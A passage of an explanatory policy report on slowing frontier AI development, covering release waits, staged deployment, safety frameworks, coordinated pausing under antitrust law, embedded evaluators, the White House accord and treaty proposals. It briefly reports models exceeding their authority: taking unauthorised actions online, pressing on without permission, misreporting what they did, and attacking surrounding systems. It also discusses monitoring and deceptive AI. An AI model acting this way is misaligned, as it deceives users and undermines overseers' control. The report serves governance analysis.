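Anthropic therefore loses roughly two days to a week per model, which does little to slow it down. The wait is more useful for testing, since two weeks give the company a chance to find a fault before the model has worked on its successor. Outsiders would need internal records to check that Anthropic was keeping to the wait, and the company itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety.

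Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, where dozens had already gone. With most delays, the company may spend the time on something other than safety, but moving a good researcher immediately shifts effort from capabilities to safety. The move may be temporary, though. In the spring, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. The staff who remain on capabilities can also get more done as AI takes over more of the research.

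*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei calls all of this an experiment and not a permanent commitment. A rival deciding whether to follow would want to know how long the experiment will last. Google has also shown no sign yet of wanting to follow. The day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in Gemini's abilities, so Anthropic is limiting a practice that its closest competitor says is working.

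### Releasing a model in stages

In staged deployment, a company lets more people use a model step by step, and tests it before each step.

1. **Internal use.** The company's staff start using the model in their work. Before they do, testers look for lying, cheating and disregard for limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that can block a model at this point.
2. **Selected partners.** A few outside organisations get the model. Testers first measure the worst it can do with its safeguards off. Under an American executive order from June, a developer can also let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before partners get it, though Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that this is voluntary.
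3. **Limited release.** More customers get access, but the company reserves the riskiest abilities for people it has vetted. Testers first try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.
4. **General release.** Anybody can use the model. By now the company should know whether the safeguards worked in the limited release, and whether its monitoring can cope with many more users.

Anthropic followed most of these steps with Mythos Preview. Before wider internal use, it gave the model a new 24-hour alignment review, but the review was too short. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The company was most concerned about long tasks on a network, which nobody can test properly in a day.

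On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports. Approved partners got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

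In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards against hacking. It reserved Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards, for partners. By then defenders had had a head start of about two months. That helps against a danger like hacking, where the same ability can repair a system or break into it.

The staged release did not slow development inside Anthropic. Staff were already using Mythos Preview for research in March, while the public did not get a comparable Claude model until June. Google had access as a Glasswing partner, but for defensive security work, so the model's help with AI research went mainly to Anthropic. Withholding a model costs the company some sales, which may eventually leave less money for research. But as long as its own researchers get access first, staging is more likely to lengthen a leader's lead than to slow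 the leader down. Anthropic's review before internal use lasted one day, and a company that wanted to slow development would have to require a long test or wait at that stage.

Staging also depends on whether the company is willing to let outsiders test its models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to its partners on 1 September without first letting the UK institute test it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company hasn't publicly explained why. A month before that release, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

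### Holding a model back, or training a skill out of it

Sometimes a model fails its test, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Its ability to finish difficult tasks seems to be related to this unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

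This decision was more expensive than a delay, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model. It protected customers from an agent that might exceed its instructions and then mislead them about it. But OpenAI already had another Astra model on sale, and Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks at most for something better. Rejecting the model did not slow OpenAI's development of later ones, which the company said it would work to make safer and expected to be more capable still.

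Anthropic has gone further in one respect, by pausing the general release of all new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Anyone can see whether it keeps to the pause, but the company itself judges when the classifiers are good enough to end it.

Moonshot faced a harder problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the model's weights. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so any protection has to be in the model itself. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

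So the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking. A model that is good at programming and reasoning can evidently work out much of how to break into a computer without having read about it. People with the weights can also train the missing knowledge back in. Still, Moonshot accepted a worse score for the sake of safety, and outsiders can test the result, which they can't do with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

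### Written promises to stop

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a document that sets capability thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The first frameworks contained fairly plain promises to stop. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what its own policy required. OpenAI followed in December with a draft that graded risks from low to critical. According to a participant in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The participant didn't expect OpenAI to keep to the spirit of this rule if powerful AI seemed close. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy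 a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

Companies soon gave more prominence to exceptions for rivals' behaviour. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but it would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed.

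A company can reasonably make an exception to its safety rules when a rival has already released something dangerous, because holding back the same thing may achieve little. But if every company has this exception, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them, and each can truthfully say that it relaxed only because another had. A company looking for a reason to relax could already point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that is strong at hacking and that anybody can download.

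By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had also loosened its promise to stop. *The Voluntary Brake* describes version 3.0 of the company's policy as relying less on a hard unilateral stop and more on a flexible system of roadmaps and reports. Anthropic can fairly answer that an honest, weaker promise is better than one it wouldn't keep, and that published reports give outsiders something to examine. But the earlier promise also protected the company from financial pressure, because it settled whether to stop before billions of dollars depended on that decision.

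Under the new policy, Anthropic would still hold back if it were ahead, until it either had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe or had used up its lead. Google and Anthropic were nearly tied in November, so Anthropic may have no lead to use up. The policy therefore requires the least delay when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

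In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level of hacking ability in Astra, and it paused work that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

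The framework led OpenAI to tighten its security and delay the release. OpenAI also had some evidence that Astra was safer than the previous model. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task, the previous model tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI wrote the safeguards, ran the tests and judged the results, all within 25 days and while rewriting the framework. The next version, GPT-6.1, was worse at staying within its authority, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

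OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Unlike rules about release, this requirement would cover the period when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and it can change any promise that goes beyond the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and leaves such extra measures to the company's older framework.

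In November, Anthropic went further than its written promise. A few weeks after saying that its models met its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, it delayed its next run, although it had no clear lead over Google. A competitor could take some encouragement from that but would be unwise to rely on it, because the delay was voluntary and Anthropic can choose differently with its next model.

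## Common rules for rival companies

Anthropic can drop its waiting period at any time, and OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework, so neither can count on the other's restraint. Companies under the same government, or allied governments, could commit to common rules through a private agreement or an agreement with officials. A legislature could also impose rules on all of them by law.

### Coordinated pausing

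The most detailed private scheme is *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023), which sets out what developers should do if one of them finds that its model is dangerous.

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
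3. Other developers hear of the failure from the company, a public notice or an auditor, and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach agreed safety thresholds.

This pause starts when a model fails a test and lasts until a safety standard is met, whereas the six-month letter set a minimum length in advance. Stopping together also gives companies less reason to avoid honest testing. A company that pauses alone after finding a danger loses ground to rivals that didn't look as hard, but it keeps most of its lead if they have to stop too. But a company that has fallen behind could fail a test on purpose to hold up the leaders, so someone other than the developers should run the tests.

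Alaga and Schuett leave the two hardest definitions open. They want a failure threshold high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to catch dangerous models, and they don't propose one. They also don't define how similar two models must be for one's failure to stop the other. They mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but companies keep most of those secret, and a company that wanted to continue could always point to some difference.

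Developers have since put much of the first two steps in place. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of no established test of whether a model could exploit software flaws. By 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models on a simulated 32-step attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training after finding faults.

Rival companies have not yet paused together. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, the scheme would have required OpenAI and Google to stop work on similar models, but neither company announced that it had. The closest thing to a joint pause came in the summer, when government restrictions delayed the release of new Anthropic and OpenAI models but did not delay training.

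### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between rivals by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", whatever the justification. These include agreements to limit output, because they usually leave customers with less choice and higher prices. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks just like an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

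Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on the version.

| What makes a company pause | Risk under competition law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Rivals may carry on |
| An agreement among developers | High, because a court might condemn it outright | Lawyers may advise against signing |
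| A shared auditor, with whom each developer signs a separate contract | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | The auditor needs real authority over all of them |
| A law | Very low | Legislatures are slow |

Commitment, notification, inspection and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Public promises such as "we will stop if you do" aren't clearly safe legally either, because courts can infer an agreement when rivals knowingly accept an invitation to act together.

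One of the two Supreme Court cases Felstead relies on is slightly more favorable to the companies than his quotation from it suggests. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns limits on output per se, but it didn't apply that rule to the limits on televised college football before it, because sports teams have to agree on some things to have a product at all. Instead, it weighed the benefits and harms of the limits, and still struck them down. Developers could ask for the same weighing, though they would struggle to argue that they can't sell AI without agreeing to pause.

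The other case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is worse for the companies than Felstead says. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. As Felstead explains, the Court rejected this defence, but it also said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A pause that only a failed test could trigger is much narrower than a ban on all competitive bidding, and Felstead thinks a court might treat it more leniently. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, which a friendly federal administration couldn't stop.

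A law requiring the pause would remove most of the problem, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Failing that, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on which safety agreements they would accept, though these wouldn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. The agencies have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

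The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against competition suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. In 2020, officials used it to let rival suppliers coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether slowing down AI would qualify.

Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up prices argued that the government had gone along with it, but the Supreme Court said that tacit approval gave them no immunity. Companies that sell in Europe would also have to comply with the European Union's own ban on restrictive agreements.

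Rivals can, however, lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would restrict competition. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore campaign together for a rule that slowed all three, although they might be sued if they privately agreed to slow down by the same amount. So antitrust law is not an excuse for failing to call for coordination. Felstead wants a narrow exception for safety, not a general exemption that AI companies could use to hide ordinary collusion.

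### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine mainly finished models, just before they went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. That danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, which nobody can learn by examining the model alone.

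Embedded evaluators are meant to fill that gap. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
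| Access | Company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Whatever each assessment needs, such as unreleased models, source code and monitoring records |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details but not bad news |

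*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto. This is an improvement, because Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier review of its risk report. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings, as it did with much of the evidence in METR's October assessment.

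The evaluators at OpenAI are investigating sensible questions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will study whether training encourages models to undermine the people controlling them, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.

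The terms are stricter than Sam Altman led people to expect on 12 September, when he promised outsiders employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilot doesn't meet that promise. He quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some other safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

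*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is normal for security holes, which criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model is misaligned, because rivals training similar models would want to know at once.

### How like a bank supervisor?

Amodei's precedent for this is banking, where regulators place supervisors inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse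 itself under the rules for accountants.

An evaluator's independence depends more on who can dismiss it than on who pays it. American national banks pay for their own supervision through fees to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they can't negotiate the fee or dismiss the examiner. METR is financially more independent than a bank supervisor, because it has traditionally relied on donations and taken no payment from developers for its evaluations, but Anthropic invited it in and can ask it to leave.

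Financial ties are more of a worry with some of the other evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, yet Accenture, a consulting firm, has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting, because the main audience for that work is OpenAI's own researchers.

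In June, Anthropic proposed a remedy in its framework for legislation, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* summarises. Each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. This would make evaluators much more like bank supervisors, but only a government could run the system.

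Even a fully independent evaluator may change little if nobody has to act on its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns of this and proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to publicly confirm or refute. A company would find it harder to ignore a report that one of its claims was false than a general statement of concern.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is fairly close to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett imagined. But neither company has announced that METR may, like that auditor, warn one of them about a danger it has found at the other, let alone stop training at both.

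### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new name for AI) with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk (for his company xAI), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which is about a page long.

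The signers wrote that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and should have "four layers of controls and audits".

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that staff fix any faults.
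3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It has no penalties, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

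The best argument for the accord is that it is already in place, whereas a treaty might take years and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had happened that summer. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed it, though they had opposed collective limits on AI that same month. Its four layers also cover training, where the July attack began, while most earlier rules had dealt with release. Within seven weeks, both Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators at work and had cited the accord, though Anthropic had promised evaluators before the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

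Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he asks whether the accord is effective, verifiable and enforceable, the test he used at the Treasury. The signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which is not a promise anyone can break. They use "will" only when they commit to meeting regularly. The accord also doesn't make safety profitable. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and a company in that position has strong reasons to spend its next dollar on a better product rather than on safety.

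Even the promise to meet raises a legal problem. Martin thinks companies could read Trump's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would overlook cooperation on safety. After *Socony-Vacuum*, relying on that would be unwise, and the signature wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs.

Martin is right that the accord binds no one, and OpenAI's restricted pilot suggests that a company can comply by doing very little. But the accord isn't worse than nothing, since companies can follow it while governments negotiate something stronger. The danger is that politicians will treat it as sufficient. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

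### Amodei's five principles for a law

Two months later, Amodei published an early outline of the law he wants. Parekh fills in several of the details.

1. Developers assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
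3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier developer.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach set capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

Parekh thinks the power to block training is the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention. Combined with the capability thresholds, it comes close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that posed no immediate danger. It would also let the agency lawfully stop several rivals at once, a power that coordinated pausing has lacked since 2023.

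Some critics think the outline asks for too little. Häggström is scathing about Anthropic's own 14-day wait, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The legal version would total 360 to 540 days, but research would continue with older models in the meantime, so the true delay would be much shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei expects Anthropic's own wait might grow over time.

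A law that sets a waiting period also has to define a new model. Developers update their models often, and a company could make many small changes, none of which obviously advanced the frontier. The law could restart the clock whenever a model's weights changed, but then even a minor safety fix would take the model out of research for another 60 days.

Others fear what officials would do with the power to stop a training run. The Commerce Department had already restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, and Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's movement. The government might well use the new power first against Anthropic, even though Anthropic had called for it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Published criteria and quick court appeals would help, but judges tend to defer to governments on national security.

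Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on research compute because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh observes that a cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds wouldn't. Amodei has therefore chosen the option investors would find easier to accept. His reason could still be right, but it should be treated with some caution.

In an essay OpenAI published the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits only as they proved that their safeguards work. According to Parekh, Altman and Brockman gave government no role and proposed no waiting period or means of enforcement. If OpenAI wants the companies to agree on those limits among themselves, it has picked the riskiest form of cooperation under competition law.

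### Where the bills stand

No American law requires a frontier developer to slow down. Much of the federal debate has been about pre-emption, or whether a national law should override state laws on the same subject. OpenAI published a federal proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specified pre-emption in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the scheme would depend on. A law like that could immediately abolish working state rules before the institutions meant to replace them exist.

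Anthropic's framework came out eight days later. It would let Congress override the states only with rules at least as strict. It would also require a risk report every six months and notice of serious incidents within 15 days, with civil penalties for false statements. Amodei now wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to.

Congress had not enacted the administration's own proposal, the White House (2026) *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by July. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but any bill will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump says AI companies should police themselves, so a federal law that slows development looks unlikely in 2027 unless another incident changes his mind.

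California may act first. On 8 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The bill largely avoids the problem with competition law because each company would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with its rivals, but Congress could still override the state law.

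Becker's bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, think in *Analyzing SB 27* that it might, quite optimistically, provide about a year of extra time. Their main worry is that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model below that threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that companies could still use during the wait. A company could therefore do its research with small models and hardly slow down.

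Enforcement would also come late, since independent checks on how companies use their compute wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. One of the analysts thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will be better researchers than any human by May 2027, a month after the bill's limits would begin.

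## Agreements between governments

Neither California nor Congress can make Chinese companies such as Moonshot slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if American companies stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Even if America and China both stopped, Scher and colleagues think some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

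Three proposals are meant to deal with this. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a halt that could last decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, under which countries would open their AI research to one another and advance together to a set level. Amodei would keep the democracies ahead by denying China advanced chips, while seeking narrower safety agreements with it.

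| | Long halt | Plan A | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | America and China, then nearly everyone | America and China, then all countries with major AI programmes or a part in making chips | Democracies, then any country that meets their standards |
| What it restricts | Large training runs, research on general AI, better AI chips | Secret research, and capabilities above a shared ceiling | Sales of chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders, release of unsafe models |
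| What stays allowed | Existing models, small training runs, AI for specific uses | Commercial use, and research that others can see | Fast development by members |
| How members enforce it | Inspections, sanctions, and finally sabotage or military strikes | Mutual monitoring, and loss of new data centres if the deal collapses | Shutting outsiders out of the chip supply |
| When it ends | When AI is safe to develop | Around 2040 in the published scenario, or later if AI still isn't safe | No end date |

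### A halt that could last decades

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is below the present frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but couldn't retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10²².

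A second limit would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach the training limit of 10²² operations in a week and the limit of 10²⁴ in two years. Someone who cheated with a cluster just under the chip limit would therefore need two years to train one forbidden model.

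Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in nine days instead of two years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars.

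America and China would run the treaty through a two-member council that acts only when both agree. A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request an inspection, and if the council approved, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. For a confirmed violation, the council could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could hack the forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed.

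Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so Taiwan could hardly sign an AI agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it and admits inspectors. It could do the same with an AI agreement.

The treaty has no end date. Members might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This clause looks nearly unenforceable against a great power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

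They don't expect anyone to sign the full treaty soon, so they also sketch a gradual start.

1. America and China issue a joint declaration, rule out certain uses of AI, and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, banks or hospitals with it.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, give each other confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
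3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect, and other countries join.

Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. For example, each country would learn something about how fast the other was moving from advance notice of a training run.

### Plan A

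Plan A also begins with a stop. America and China declare where their chips are, and the whole world pauses new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters, but keep customers' conversations private and don't release the weights of their best models. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other countries can see what those companies do.

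In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the two governments then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

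The AI Futures Project wants research to be published so that laggards can catch up. A company gains less by rushing if its rivals will soon know what it has learned, and publication also keeps anyone from having a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

If the deal collapsed, the chips built in the meantime would speed up the race. To guard against this, each country in the scenario builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the details, in which China builds in Canada, America builds in Mongolia, and each would rather destroy its chips than let the other have them. The scheme is ingenious, but Congress would have to let American companies put their most valuable equipment on China's border. It also covers only new data centres, so at best it returns everyone to where they were when they signed.

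The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this was like playing Russian roulette with everyone, but that the alternatives were worse. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions.

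If the risk without Plan A is 50 percent, every 10 percentage points added to Plan A's chance of happening would lower the overall risk by 3.5 points. If the figures are anywhere near right, that would justify a great deal of effort on a plan that will probably fail. The figures are guesses, though, and Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* mentions that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

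The choice between Plan A and a long halt depends mainly on how long a treaty can last. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and it would rather use that time to build AIs that can help with alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, adds that a government with a small hidden stock of chips might build superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years, so a treaty might not prevent it for longer than that even if nobody openly broke the agreement.

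Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem turns out to be easy. They also doubt that early human-level AIs would be trustworthy enough to help. In an Anthropic experiment in April, Claude agents made rapid progress on a narrow alignment problem, which counts slightly in favour of Plan A. But people could score the results automatically, and a deceptive AI would do its damage on problems its overseers couldn't score.

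The two camps are closer than their timetables suggest. The AI Futures Project says the best kind of halt would stop frontier development, give the world several years to plan, and then let development resume. Scher and colleagues would also let it resume eventually, so the two camps disagree mostly about how much evidence of safety to demand before the first step in resuming.

### Keeping the democracies ahead

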